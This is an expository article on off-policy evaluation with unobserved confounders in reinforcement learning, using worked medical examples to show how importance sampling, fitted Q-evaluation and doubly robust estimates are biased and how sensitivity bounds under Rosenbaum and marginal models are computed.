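# Off-policy evaluation with unobserved confounders: estimating policy values from confounded data and the error margins they need

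## What does off-policy evaluation estimate, and how does a hidden variable bias it?

Off-policy evaluation (OPE) estimates how well a decision rule would perform, using records made while a different rule was in force. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the study of how machines can learn to make sequences of decisions. Medical statisticians address a closely related problem when they compare "dynamic treatment regimes", rules that choose each treatment based on the patient's history so far. Analysts use OPE when a trial of the new rule would be expensive, risky or unethical. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Li, 2016) lists robotics, marketing, medicine and public policy as typical fields.

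Old records can show how well a new decision rule would work only if the analyst can separate the effects of past decisions from the reasons behind them. Most methods assume that the records contain every variable that affected both the decisions and the results. A missing variable of this kind is called an unobserved confounder, and collecting more records of the same kind does not remove the bias it causes. *Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observable Environments* (Tennenholtz, Mannor and Shalit, 2020) gives an example from traffic cameras. Suppose rested drivers drive faster than tired drivers and also have fewer accidents. The footage does not show tiredness, so a naive analyst would conclude that driving fast is safe.

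### A treatment decision as a decision process

*Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati et al., 2019) uses sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, as an example. When a patient arrives in intensive care, the team decides whether to start antibiotics at once. Over the following hours, it decides whether to use vasopressors, which raise blood pressure, and mechanical ventilation. Suppose a hospital wants to know how patients would fare under an automated rule that always starts antibiotics on arrival. It has records of many past patients, but clinicians treated them by their own judgement.

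The usual model for such a problem is a Markov decision process (MDP). At each step t the patient is in a state sₜ, such as a set of vital signs. The team takes an action aₜ, a reward rₜ follows, and the patient moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the current state and action. "Markov" means that the current state is assumed to contain everything from the past that matters for the future. The number of decisions in an episode, H, is called the horizon. In the simulator that Namkoong and colleagues used, the state combines a diabetes indicator with heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen and glucose levels, and three yes-or-no treatments make eight possible actions.

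A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. The clinicians' habits form the behaviour policy, written b here, which produced the data and which nobody may ever have written down. The automated rule is the evaluation policy, written π. Its value is the expected total reward if the hospital put it into use:

V(π) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H], where π chooses the actions.

Many papers multiply later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, but the formulas here use γ = 1. If the only reward is a 1 when a patient leaves intensive care alive, V(π) is the survival rate under the rule.

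The records may contain few or no episodes that π would have produced. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) describes the gap as one between seeing and doing. P(y | a) is the probability of outcome y among patients who happened to receive action a. P(y | do(a)) is the probability of y if someone imposes a, regardless of what would otherwise have determined the action. A policy's value depends on probabilities of the second kind, but passively collected records provide the first kind, so every estimator needs an assumption that justifies substituting one for the other.

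### Importance sampling, fitted Q-evaluation and doubly robust estimation

Importance sampling reweights the recorded episodes. Let hₜ be the recorded history up to decision t, including the current state. The ratio

ρₜ = π(aₜ | hₜ) / b(aₜ | hₜ)

compares how likely the two policies were to take the action that the clinicians in fact took. With W = ρ₁ × ρ₂ × … × ρ_H, the value is

V(π) = E[W × (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H)], where b chooses the actions.

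An episode that π would have produced twice as often as b gets a weight of two, and an episode that π would never have produced gets a weight of zero. The method needs no model of how patients respond to treatment, but its estimates can have high variance. W is a product of H ratios, so a handful of episodes can end up with most of the weight, and Jiang and Li note that the variance easily grows exponentially with the horizon. A step-wise version reduces the variance somewhat by weighting each reward only with the ratios up to its own step.

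Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE), which Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, introduced, uses regression instead of weights. Let Qₜ(s, a) be the expected reward from step t to the end if the team takes action a in state s and follows π afterwards. The analyst starts at the last decision and regresses the final reward on state and action. Averaging the result over the actions that π would choose gives the value of each state at that step, Vₜ(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) Qₜ(s, a). The analyst then moves back one step and repeats the regression with a new target, the reward at that step plus the value of the state that followed:

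Qₜ(s, a) = E[rₜ + Vₜ₊₁(sₜ₊₁) | sₜ = s, aₜ = a].

After H regressions, the estimate is the average of V₁ over the patients' initial states. This method avoids the product of ratios, so its estimate tends to have lower variance. But each regression is limited to a class of functions, such as linear functions or neural networks of a certain size, and any misfit adds error to the estimate.

Doubly robust estimation combines weights and regression. It starts from the regression's prediction and adds a weighted correction for the amount by which the recorded result missed that prediction. For a single decision, each record contributes

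V̂(s) + ρ(r − Q̂(s, a)),

where the hats mark fitted quantities. Jiang and Li extended the formula to many decisions by applying the correction at every step, from the last to the first. If the weights are right, the correction removes the regression's bias. If the regression is right, the correction averages to zero even with wrong weights. An accurate regression also leaves small residuals for the weights to multiply, which lowers the variance.

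### Sequential ignorability

All of these methods, in their standard form, need sequential ignorability, also known as no unobserved confounding. The definition uses potential outcomes, which are the states and rewards that would follow for a given patient under every possible sequence of actions. The records contain only the outcomes for the sequence the patient actually received. Namkoong and colleagues define a behaviour policy as satisfying sequential ignorability if, at every step, the action is independent of all future potential states and rewards given the recorded history. For example, if two groups of patients have identical records but only one received antibiotics, the condition implies that the groups would have fared equally well on average had both received the same treatment.

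Two other conditions, consistency and overlap, are less contentious. Consistency requires the recorded result to be the potential outcome of the treatment the patient received. Overlap requires clinicians to have sometimes taken each action that π might take in the situations π would produce. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, adds that each action label should denote one well-defined treatment and that one patient's treatment should not affect another patient.

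In the sepsis case, sequential ignorability is doubtful at the first decision. An emergency physician told Namkoong and colleagues that unrecorded factors affecting the patient's outcome often influence the initial use of antibiotics. For instance, undiagnosed heart failure can delay the diagnosis of sepsis and therefore the antibiotics. They worry less about later decisions, because a trained team then follows standard protocols based on recorded signs.

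### A worked example

An example with one decision and invented numbers shows the size and source of the bias. Each patient has a hidden complication (U = 0) with probability 0.5; otherwise, U = 1. Clinicians notice the complication, but the records omit it. They give immediate antibiotics (action 1) with probability 0.8 if U = 1 and 0.2 if U = 0; otherwise, they wait (action 0). Treatment succeeds with probability 0.9 if U = 1 and 0.3 if U = 0, whichever action they take, so the true value of either action is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. The expected counts among 1,000 patients are as follows:

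| Group | Action | Patients | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U = 1 | 1 | 400 | 360 | 0.90 |
| U = 1 | 0 | 100 | 90 | 0.90 |
| U = 0 | 1 | 100 | 30 | 0.30 |
| U = 0 | 0 | 400 | 120 | 0.30 |
| All patients | 1 | 500 | 390 | 0.78 |
| All patients | 0 | 500 | 210 | 0.42 |

An analyst who can't observe U has only the last two rows, in which antibiotics appear to raise the success rate from 42% to 78%. The 78% is correct for the patients clinicians chose to treat, four fifths of whom had U = 1. It is too high as a forecast for a rule that treats everyone, because only half of all patients have U = 1.

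Let π be the policy that always takes action 1. Importance sampling weights each episode by its probability under π divided by its probability under b, and it relies on sequential ignorability in the denominator. The terms for the patient's response cancel, provided that the remaining action probabilities are conditional on everything the clinicians acted on. Clinicians treat with probability 0.8 if U = 1 and 0.2 if U = 0, so the correct weights for treated patients are 1.25 and 5, which give an estimate of (360 × 1.25 + 30 × 5) / 1,000 = 0.6. The records allow one to estimate only the blended probability of 0.5, so every treated patient gets a weight of 2 and the estimate becomes 390 × 2 / 1,000 = 0.78. Tennenholtz and colleagues make the general point that the correct weights require action probabilities given the unobserved state, which nobody can estimate from data that lack that state.

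FQE relies on the assumption in each regression, because it treats the average result among patients who received an action as the average result if someone imposed it. Bruns-Smith (2021), in *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain*, derives the exact correction for a hidden variable drawn afresh at each step. The correction weights each record by b(a | s) / b(a | s, u), the average probability of the action divided by the clinician's actual probability of choosing it. In the example these weights are 0.625 and 2.5, and the corrected average among treated patients is (360 × 0.625 + 30 × 2.5) / 500 = 0.6. Ordinary regression gives every record a weight of 1 and returns 0.78. Bruns-Smith also shows that the blended probability b(a | s) can still be estimated without bias. A model can therefore predict the clinicians' recorded choices perfectly well without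 reducing the bias from confounding. With several decisions, each regression takes the output of a biased later regression as its target, which is one way the bias can grow with the horizon.

Doubly robust estimation normally needs only the regression or the weights to be correct, but the hidden variable biases both. Even if the analyst knew the true success rate, 0.6, and used it as the regression's prediction, the estimate would be wrong. The correction, with its weight of 2, would average 500 × 2 × (0.78 − 0.6) / 1,000 = 0.18 and move the estimate from 0.6 to 0.78. Wrong weights are harmless only when the regression matches the recorded averages, and here the hidden variable biases those averages.

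A new policy can ignore U without causing difficulty, as long as the records contain U. Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Runtime Confounding*, study systems that may not use a variable after deployment, for example because the law protects it, although the historical logs include it. Their ratio has the restricted policy in the numerator and the full-information behaviour policy in the denominator, like the weights of 1.25 and 5 above. Weighting by this ratio recovers the restricted policy's value under sequential ignorability given the full logs. Analysts commonly drop the variable from the denominator too, but they then estimate a different quantity.

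Confounding can also act through the transitions between states, and it can make a policy look worse than it is. Rawat simulates decisions about replacing an engine. A hidden grade, drawn afresh each period, changes the chance that a low-mileage engine degrades from 0.3 to 0.7 and the chance that the operator keeps it from 0.25 to 0.75. Half of the low-mileage engines would degrade if all were kept regardless of grade, but 60% of those kept in the logs do. The policy of keeping at low mileage and replacing at high mileage is worth 5.34 from the low-mileage state, but the logged transitions imply 4.74. Estimates from simulated data sets of 2,000 episodes fell short by almost exactly the same amount. When the data included the grade, averaging over it cut the error from about 0.60 to 0.01.

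### Sampling, approximation and confounding error

An estimate can miss the true value for three reasons, each with its own remedy. Let v̂ be the estimate from n episodes with some class of regression functions. Let v_F be the number it would approach with unlimited data and the same class, and v_D the number that an unrestricted regression would extract from unlimited data of the same kind. Then

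v̂ − V(π) = (v̂ − v_F) + (v_F − v_D) + (v_D − V(π)).

The terms on the right are, in order, the sampling error, the approximation error and the confounding error.

A standard confidence interval measures only sampling error, which shrinks as records accumulate. In the example, about 500 of the 1,000 patients received action 1, and the 95% confidence interval for their success rate runs from roughly 0.74 to 0.82. With 100,000 patients, it runs from 0.776 to 0.784. Both intervals exclude the true value of 0.6, and the larger data set makes the wrong estimate look more certain.

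Approximation error depends on the class of functions. *Sample Complexity of Nonparametric Off-Policy Evaluation on Low-Dimensional Manifolds using Deep Networks* (2022) splits the error of fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) into statistical and approximation parts, and shows that a larger network fits the true function more closely but has higher variance. *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* (2025) also bounds the error by separate statistical and approximation terms. Le and colleagues first prove their guarantee for a class rich enough to represent every regression target, where the approximation error is zero, and then treat the general case. Jiang and Li consider the approximation error impossible to estimate in general, so they distrust regression alone as a basis for credible evaluation.

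In the example, the confounding error stays at 0.18 for action 1 and −0.18 for action 0, regardless of the sample size or the function class. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, 2025) calls conventional model learning "fundamentally inconsistent" in such settings. In statistics, an inconsistent estimate does not converge on the true value as data accumulate. Tennenholtz and colleagues saw this error in a synthetic medical environment with four time steps, even with ten million simulated episodes. The importance-sampling estimate drifted further from the truth as they increased the hidden variables' influence on a scale from 0 to 1. Above 0.3, it wrongly ranked the evaluation policy above the behaviour policy. They also searched for atypical environments and found one in which importance sampling stayed unbiased despite the confounding, so a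 hidden confounder makes bias likely but not certain.

The errors can cancel each other. In the example, a regression that cannot depend on the action would fit the overall success rate of 0.6. Its approximation error of −0.18 would exactly offset the confounding error, and the analyst would get the right answer by coincidence. Agreement between an estimate and a later trial is therefore weak evidence about the size of any one of the three errors.

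Published error bounds usually cover only the first two. Kim and colleagues, for instance, divide the error of their doubly robust estimator into a sampling term, a bias term from the fitted quantities, and a remainder that they control by fitting and evaluating on separate parts of the data. The bias term is the product of the errors in the estimated behaviour policy and the estimated Q function, so it can approach zero quickly even when each error shrinks slowly. Their decomposition is complete because their logs include the confounder. If the logs omitted it, the same algebra would describe convergence to 0.78. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) concludes that evaluation requires additional causal assumptions or auxiliary variables when the confounder is unobserved.

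### Confounding and partial observability

Decision problems often have hidden variables without confounding. The standard model for these problems is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the decision-maker receives only incomplete or noisy observations of the state. Rawat treats the hidden state in a POMDP as a modelling challenge, because the decision-maker knows that information is missing and plans using beliefs about it. In a confounded MDP, the challenge is identification, which concerns whether the data and assumptions determine the policy's value at all. Standard estimators then give biased results with no visible sign of the bias.

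A hidden variable biases the estimate only if it influences both the behaviour policy's action and what follows it. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes that the recorded data come from a demonstrator who chooses each action using both the state and a hidden variable, while the policy under evaluation uses only the state. If the clinicians in the example tossed a fair coin instead of using what they noticed about U, then U would no longer influence the action, though it would still be missing from the records and still affect recovery. Each action would go to 250 patients with U = 1 and 250 with U = 0, and both actions would show 300 successes among 500 patients, which is the true rate of 0.6.

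When a policy makes several decisions, partial observability can bias estimates even without confounding. Bruns-Smith separates hidden variables that are memoryless, such as an oil-price shock that strikes independently each quarter, from persistent ones, such as a patient's socio-economic status. With a memoryless variable, the recorded states still form an MDP, and confounding is the only problem. With a persistent one, earlier states and actions carry information about the hidden variable, so the current recorded state no longer summarises the past. Regression on the current state can then be biased even in data from a randomised trial, though importance sampling and regression on the whole recorded history remain valid. Those two methods also fail if the behaviour policy responded to the persistent variable, which Bruns-Smith expects to be the usual case in medicine.

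## What can no amount of confounded data reveal?

In the antibiotics example, the true value of 0.6 came from rows of the table that the analyst cannot see. The visible rows fit other hospitals equally well. At a second hospital, clinicians might toss a fair coin to decide whether to treat each patient, and antibiotics might raise the chance of success from 0.42 to 0.78. Its records would show the same 390 successes among 500 treated patients and 210 among 500 untreated ones, but the true value of treating everyone there would be 0.78. Any calculation that uses only the records gives the same answer for both hospitals, so it must be wrong for at least one of them.

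Statisticians call a value identified if every process that satisfies the assumptions and produces the observed data gives the same value. In the example, the value of treating everyone is not identified, because the records don't show how the 500 untreated patients would have fared with antibiotics. It could be anywhere from 0.39, if none of them would have recovered, to 0.89, if all of them would have. With more records, we could estimate these two bounds more precisely, but they would not move closer together.

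*Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) states this result for a single decision, and *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Kallus and Zhou, 2020) states it for the long-run average reward of a process that never ends. Assuming only that some hidden variable accounts for the clinicians' choices does not help. Namkoong and colleagues point out that this variable could be the complete list of a patient's potential outcomes. Such a list always exists, so the assumption excludes nothing.

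### One hidden coin behind every decision

With several decisions, even a weak hidden influence can produce a large error. Namkoong and colleagues show this with an example with no states. A fair coin U lands on 0 or 1 before the episode starts. The clinicians then make H decisions, each between action 0 and action 1. The final reward equals U whatever they choose, so every policy is worth 0.5.

The coin does influence the actions. At each step the probability of action 1 is

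√Γ / (1 + √Γ) if U = 1, and 1 / (1 + √Γ) if U = 0.

The odds of action 1 (its probability divided by the probability of the alternative) are √Γ in one case and 1/√Γ in the other. The ratio of these odds is Γ, the sensitivity parameter in Paul Rosenbaum's model for single decisions. When Γ = 1, the hidden variable does not influence the action. When Γ = 2, the clinicians choose action 1 with probability 0.59 in one case and 0.41 in the other, a difference few people would notice on a ward.

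Suppose the analyst wants the value of always taking action 1. Only episodes with H actions of type 1 match that policy. They occur with these probabilities:

P(all actions 1, reward 1) = Γ^(H/2) / [2(1 + √Γ)^H]

P(all actions 1, reward 0) = 1 / [2(1 + √Γ)^H]

Importance sampling with the recorded history gives all the matching episodes the same weight, one divided by their total probability. With unlimited data, the estimate is therefore the share of matching episodes that end with a reward of 1:

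Γ^(H/2) / (1 + Γ^(H/2)).

At Γ = 2, the estimated value of always taking action 1 is 0.59 for one decision, 0.85 for five and 0.97 for ten. The estimate for always taking action 0 is one minus these values, so it falls to 0.03 at ten decisions. An analyst would therefore see a large benefit from action 1, which has no effect. Among 100,000 episodes of ten decisions, about 245 would consist entirely of action 1, and about 238 of those would end with a reward.

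Each matching action multiplies the odds that U = 1 by √Γ, so selecting episodes in which the clinicians' actions matched the evaluation policy in effect selects those with U = 1. Namkoong and colleagues warn that this matters most when an analyst compares many policies and picks the best, because the chosen policy may be the one that the confounding favours most.

The example violates only sequential ignorability; overlap and consistency still hold. The records contain no sign of the violation, because a process without any hidden variable could have produced them. In that process, the actions cause the reward. After k actions of type 1, the reward is 1 with probability Γ^(k−H/2) / (1 + Γ^(k−H/2)), and the clinicians choose each action based on their earlier ones. Every recorded sequence has the same probability as before, but here 0.97 is the correct value.

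### Two worlds with memoryless confounding

The coin stays the same for the whole episode, but a memoryless confounder, which takes a fresh value at every step, can also make a policy's value impossible to determine from the data. Kausik, Lu and colleagues (2022) prove this in Theorem 1 of *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding* by constructing two processes that produce identical data but have different policy values.

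In a simplified version, each decision leads to a good state, with a reward of 1, or a bad state, with a reward of 0. Before each decision, a hidden condition is favourable or adverse. Action 1 leads to the good state if the condition is favourable and to the bad state if it is adverse. Action 0 leads to each state with probability 0.5. The evaluation policy always takes action 1.

The two worlds differ in how often the condition is favourable and in how the clinicians respond to it. In World A it is favourable with probability ½ + ε, but clinicians lean slightly against using action 1 at those times. In World B it is favourable with probability ½ − ε, and they lean slightly towards action 1. The clinicians' leaning exactly offsets the difference in frequency, since both worlds give

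P(favourable, action 1) = (½ + ε)(½ − ε) = P(adverse, action 1).

With ε = 0.02 and a horizon of 50, the numbers are as follows:

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the condition is favourable | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Probability of action 1 when favourable | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Probability of action 1 when adverse | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Per 10,000 decisions: action 1, then good state | 2,496 | 2,496 |
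| Per 10,000 decisions: action 1, then bad state | 2,496 | 2,496 |
| Per 10,000 decisions: action 0 | 5,008 | 5,008 |
| Value of always taking action 1 for 50 decisions | 26 | 24 |

Neither the hidden condition nor the clinicians' choice depends on earlier steps, so the recorded data from the two worlds match over whole episodes as well as single decisions. No test on those data can tell the worlds apart. In general, the policy values are H(½ + ε) and H(½ − ε), which differ by 2εH. An estimator that returns one number for both worlds must therefore be off by at least εH (here, 1) in one of them.

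Standard methods return 25, halfway between the two possible true values, and no other estimate has a smaller worst-case error. But the confidence interval is misleading, as it was in the antibiotics example. With 10,000 episodes, the usual 95% interval runs from about 24.9 to 25.1 and excludes both possible true values.

The hidden influence in this example is tiny. Γ, which compares the odds of an action under two hidden values, is 1.17. Kausik and colleagues' parameter, written Λ here, compares the odds under one hidden value with the odds averaged over all of them, and is only 1.087. For small ε, both parameters exceed 1 by an amount proportional to ε. Kausik and colleagues conclude that no consistent estimator exists whenever Λ may exceed 1. The analyst in this example may know that the confounder is memoryless, that nothing changes over time and that Γ is at most 1.17. The only missing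 assumption is sequential ignorability, which the clinicians barely violate.

Without a limit on the parameter, the gap between the two values can cover almost the whole range of rewards. Kausik and colleagues set ε to ½ − 1/H², which makes the values 49.98 and 0.02 at H = 50. Part of that gap comes from scarce evidence, because at this ε the clinicians take action 1 in fewer than one in a thousand decisions. If they took each action half the time in a process of this kind, the two values could differ by at most 0.5 per decision, or 25 in total.

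### How memory changes the size of the problem

With Γ = 1.17 and 50 decisions in both examples, the infinite-data estimate in the hidden coin example is 0.98 when the truth is 0.5, an error of 48% of the largest possible reward. In the two worlds example, the error is 1 out of 50, or 2%. The coin example has the larger error because every action carries information about the same hidden value, while the memoryless confounder in the two worlds distorts each step separately. Neither example is the worst case of its kind. When a decision affects later states, errors from memoryless confounding can accumulate faster than they do here, though Kausik and colleagues prove an upper limit on the error of FQE.

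Kallus and Zhou describe the difficulty in terms of weights. The correct weight for an episode is a product of H ratios, each with an unknown denominator, the probability of the action given the hidden variable. If Λ = 1.087 and there are two equally common actions, each correct ratio may be between 0.96 and 1.04 times its estimate. If the hidden variable can also change over time in any way, the errors may all be in the same direction, and over 50 decisions the correct product may be anywhere from 0.13 to 8.4 times its estimate. An analyst who guards against every such combination has to be what Kallus and Zhou call "exponentially conservative".

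They avoid this by ruling out confounders that past actions influence. They call the rest "memoryless", a word they use more broadly than usual, since they say it also covers a trait that stays fixed throughout. Kausik and colleagues use the narrower meaning, though they let each new draw of the confounder depend on the current recorded state.

Bruns-Smith compared lower bounds on a policy's value with and without the narrower assumption that the confounder is memoryless, using a method by Namkoong and colleagues for the bounds without it. He tested four simulated problems in which a hidden variable affected only the first decision. In a problem with 20 decisions, the evaluation policy's estimated value was −15.7 when confounding was ignored. The lower bound was −16.0 with the memoryless assumption and −64.5 without it. The existing policy's value was about −18.2, so only the bound of −16.0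 could show that the evaluation policy was an improvement. In a grid-navigation problem, the estimate ignoring confounding was −0.36, and the lower bound was −0.41 with the assumption and −2.39 without it.

The memoryless assumption probably does not explain the whole gap. Bruns-Smith's method also limits how much the hidden variable can change the transitions between states, while the method of Namkoong and colleagues does not, and the two methods define the sensitivity parameter differently. When he used the same parameter value for both methods, the bounds without the memoryless assumption improved in two problems but remained unusable in the other two. This matters for medical data, where hidden variables usually persist and so violate the memoryless assumption.

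### Memory without confounding

In Theorem 6, Kausik and colleagues instead drop the assumption that the hidden variable has no memory. The behaviour policy does not depend on this variable, so Γ = 1, but regression on the current state can still be biased, even in a randomised trial. They prove that FQE's error can be nearly as large as the value itself, however much data there is.

Their construction can be read as a drug that works only while treatment is uninterrupted. Each patient starts in a good state, which is recorded, and is also "responsive", which is not. A responsive patient who receives the drug stays responsive and is always in the good state at the next step. A single missed dose ends the response permanently. In every other case, the next state is good with probability 1/H, where H is the horizon. The reward is 1 for giving the drug in the good state and 0 otherwise. The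 evaluation policy always gives the drug, so the patient remains responsive and the policy's value is H.

In the data, a fair coin decides each dose, and only 1 patient in 1,024 is still responsive at step 11. Other patients reach the good state by luck, so fewer than 5% of the patients in the good state at that step are still responsive. FQE compares patients by recorded state and action, so it pools the two groups. Its regression implies that a treated patient in the good state has about a 7% chance of staying there, whereas under the evaluation policy the chance is 100%. Working backwards through all 50 steps gives an estimate of about 6.9. The true value grows in proportion to the horizon H, but the FQE estimate grows no faster than log H.

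The data are good by the usual measures. The evaluation policy is never more than twice as likely as the behaviour policy to take an action, and every recorded state and action it would produce appears regularly at every step. But the data rarely include patients who are still responsive after many steps, which is the hidden situation the evaluation policy would create.

FQE is too low here, but with different rewards it could be too high. If giving the drug earned a reward of 1 in the bad state and 0 in the good state, the policy would be worth 0, but FQE would return about 43.1. Versions of FQE that allow for confounding would not help, because they adjust only for a hidden influence on the behaviour policy's actions. At Γ = 1 there is no such influence, so they return the same number as ordinary FQE.

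The value is identified in this construction, unlike in the hidden-coin and two-worlds examples. Because the doses are random, importance sampling over whole episodes converges to 50. But it relies on episodes in which the random choice was "treat" at all 50 steps, which happens about once in 10¹⁵ episodes. Theorem 6 therefore applies only to FQE and methods built on it. Kausik and colleagues say that other methods for confounders with memory remain to be explored.

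Later work has found that some policy values are identified, but no method can estimate them from a practical amount of data. Zhang and Jiang (2025), in *Statistical Tractability of Off-policy Evaluation of History-dependent Policies in POMDPs*, studied evaluation policies that respond to the whole observed history. They proved that in several settings no model-free method can evaluate such policies efficiently, and that a simple model-based method avoids some of these limits. Jajoo (2026), in *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging*, settled a case they had left open, in which the behaviour policy also depends on history. He constructed two processes that visit every hidden state frequently in the data. Telling them apart well enough to estimate a policy's value to within 1/8 still takes a number of episodes proportional to (3/2)^H, where H is the number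 of decisions, even for an analyst who knows both models exactly. This factor is about 58 for 10 decisions and 640 million for 50. So many episodes are needed because a reset in the process erases the evidence about the one unknown transition that determines the value.

### What the results leave possible

An analyst can still estimate a range. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* builds on a lower bound for a policy's value that an analyst can estimate consistently from confounded records, knowing only the limits on the reward. The figure of 0.39 for always giving antibiotics is such a bound. These ranges are often too wide to guide a choice. Always treating could be worth anything from 0.39 to 0.89, and never treating anything from 0.21 to 0.71. With two actions and no further assumptions, the ranges always overlap, so an analyst can never use them to prove that one action is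 better.

A narrower range requires information that the records do not contain. Analysts can set a defensible limit on Γ or Λ. The range then shrinks towards the standard estimate as the limit approaches 1, provided that the standard method is valid without confounding. Analysts can also assume that confounding is restricted to certain decisions, as Namkoong and colleagues do by assuming that it affects only one known decision. A third option is to collect auxiliary variables, which are extra measurements that carry information about the hidden confounder or the choice of action.

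Assumptions about memory can also help. If the analyst knew that a fixed hidden type influenced every action in the coin example, they could identify the type from a long episode, because at Γ = 2 action 1 would make up about 59% of the actions for one type and 41% for the other. Averaging the results for the two types would then give the correct value of 0.5. The records alone could not justify that calculation, because the process in which the actions cause the reward fits them equally well.

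## How far can one decision's value move if hidden influence is limited?

The range of 0.39 to 0.89 for always giving antibiotics comes from an argument that the economist Charles Manski published in 1990. It needs only a known minimum and maximum for the reward. For a reward of 0 or 1, Bellot and Dhir (2026), in *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification*, state the bounds in a form equivalent to

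P(action a, success) ≤ V(a) ≤ P(action a, success) + P(another action).

The width of the range equals the share of patients who did not receive the action, which is half for both actions in the example. If clinicians had given antibiotics to only 5% of patients, the range for action 1 would be 0.95 wide. To narrow the range, an analyst has to assume a limit on how much treated and untreated patients differ in ways the records omit.

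### Two limits on the hidden influence

A sensitivity model sets such a limit with a single number. The two most common ones restrict the odds of an action: Rosenbaum's model, with the parameter Γ, and the marginal sensitivity model, which Zhiqiang Tan introduced in 2006, with the parameter Λ. For every recorded situation s and all hidden values u and u′, the two models require

1/Γ ≤ odds(a | s, u) / odds(a | s, u′) ≤ Γ (Rosenbaum),

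1/Λ ≤ odds(a | s, u) / odds(a | s) ≤ Λ (marginal).

In the example, the odds of treatment are 4 if U = 1 and 0.25 if U = 0, and the blended odds in the records are 1. The odds for the two values of U differ by a factor of 16, so Γ = 16. Each differs from the blended odds by a factor of 4, so Λ = 4.

According to *Model-assisted sensitivity analysis for treatment effects under unmeasured confounding* (Tan, 2022), a marginal limit of Λ implies a Rosenbaum limit of Λ², and a Rosenbaum limit of Γ implies a marginal limit of Γ. Dalal and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2025), in *Partial Identification of Causal Effects for Endogenous Continuous Treatments*, describe Γ as limiting the diameter of a set and Λ as limiting its radius. Many papers write Γ for both, so readers have to check which one is meant. The clinicians in the example just satisfy a marginal limit of 4 but would violate a Rosenbaum limit of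 4.

Neither model restricts how strongly the hidden variable affects the outcome. The bounds therefore allow for a confounder that predicts recovery perfectly.

### The sharp bounds under Λ

Dorn and Guo (2021), in *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing*, derived the narrowest possible bounds for a decision between two actions. They start from the weight 1 / b(a | s, u), which an analyst who could see U would give each patient who received action a.

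The limit on the odds becomes a limit on this weight. The inverse of a probability is one plus the inverse of the odds, so with b short for the blended probability b(a | s), the weight must lie between

1 + (1/Λ) × (1 − b)/b and 1 + Λ × (1 − b)/b.

With b = 0.5 and Λ = 4, the limits are 1.25 and 5. These are also the correct weights for treated patients with U = 1 and U = 0, respectively, because U affects the clinicians' decisions in the example as strongly as Λ allows.

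The weights of the treated patients must also add up to the total number of patients, treated and untreated. A patient with hidden value u receives the action with probability b(a | s, u) and, if treated, is counted 1 / b(a | s, u) times, so each patient counts once on average. In the example, the weights of the 500 treated patients must add up to 1,000, an average of 2. If the records include other variables, the same condition applies within every recorded situation.

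The remaining task is to find the weights that make the value as high or as low as possible. For the upper bound, suppose one recovered patient has a weight below 5 and one who did not recover has a weight above 1.25. Shifting weight from the second patient to the first raises the estimate and leaves the total weight unchanged. The estimate is therefore highest when the best results have the maximum weight and the rest have the minimum. If a share h of treated patients has the maximum weight, then 5h + 1.25(1 − h) = 2, so h = 0.2. In general, h = 1/(Λ + 1), whatever the blended probability. Among patients who received the action, the cutoff for the upper bound is the Λ/(Λ + 1) quantile of the results, and the cutoff for the lower bound is the 1/(Λ + 1) quantile.

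For the upper bound on V(1), 100 of the 390 successes get a weight of 5, and the other 400 treated patients, 290 of them successes, get 1.25:

(100 × 5 + 290 × 1.25) / 1,000 = 0.8625.

For the lower bound, 100 failures get a weight of 5 and everyone else gets 1.25:

(390 × 1.25) / 1,000 = 0.4875.

The same steps for the untreated patients give 0.2625 to 0.6375. Other limits give these ranges:

| Limit Λ | Always treating | Never treating |
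|---|---|---|
| 1 (no hidden influence) | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.67 to 0.835 | 0.315 to 0.565 |
| 2.64 | 0.60 to 0.848 | 0.290 to 0.60 |
| 4 (the true figure) | 0.4875 to 0.8625 | 0.2625 to 0.6375 |
| No limit (Manski) | 0.39 to 0.89 | 0.21 to 0.71 |

At Λ = 2, both ranges exclude the true value of 0.6, so an analyst who set the limit too low would still conclude that antibiotics help. The two ranges first touch at Λ = 29/11, or about 2.64.

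Dorn and Guo prove that every set of weights satisfying both conditions corresponds to some process that would have produced the same records, so no valid method can give a narrower range from the same assumptions. They also prove that a single process can put one action at its lower bound and the other at its upper bound, so at Λ = 4 the effect of antibiotics can be anything from 0.4875 − 0.6375 = −0.15 to 0.8625 − 0.2625 = 0.60. Proving the corresponding result in Rosenbaum's model requires an extra symmetry assumption.

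### What happens without the averaging constraint

An influential earlier method, by Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya (2019), uses the same limits on the weights but divides by the total weight instead of constraining their average. In the example, its upper bound gives all 390 successes a weight of 5 and all 110 failures a weight of 1.25, for a value of 1,950 / 2,087.5 = 0.934. The lower bound is 487.5 / 1,037.5 = 0.470. The upper bound exceeds Manski's 0.89, so no process could produce both that value and these records. Its weights add up to about 2,088, more than twice the hospital's number of patients.

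Looser bounds also make a finding look more fragile than it is. Without the constraint, the ranges for the two actions first touch at a Λ of about 2.21 instead of 2.64.

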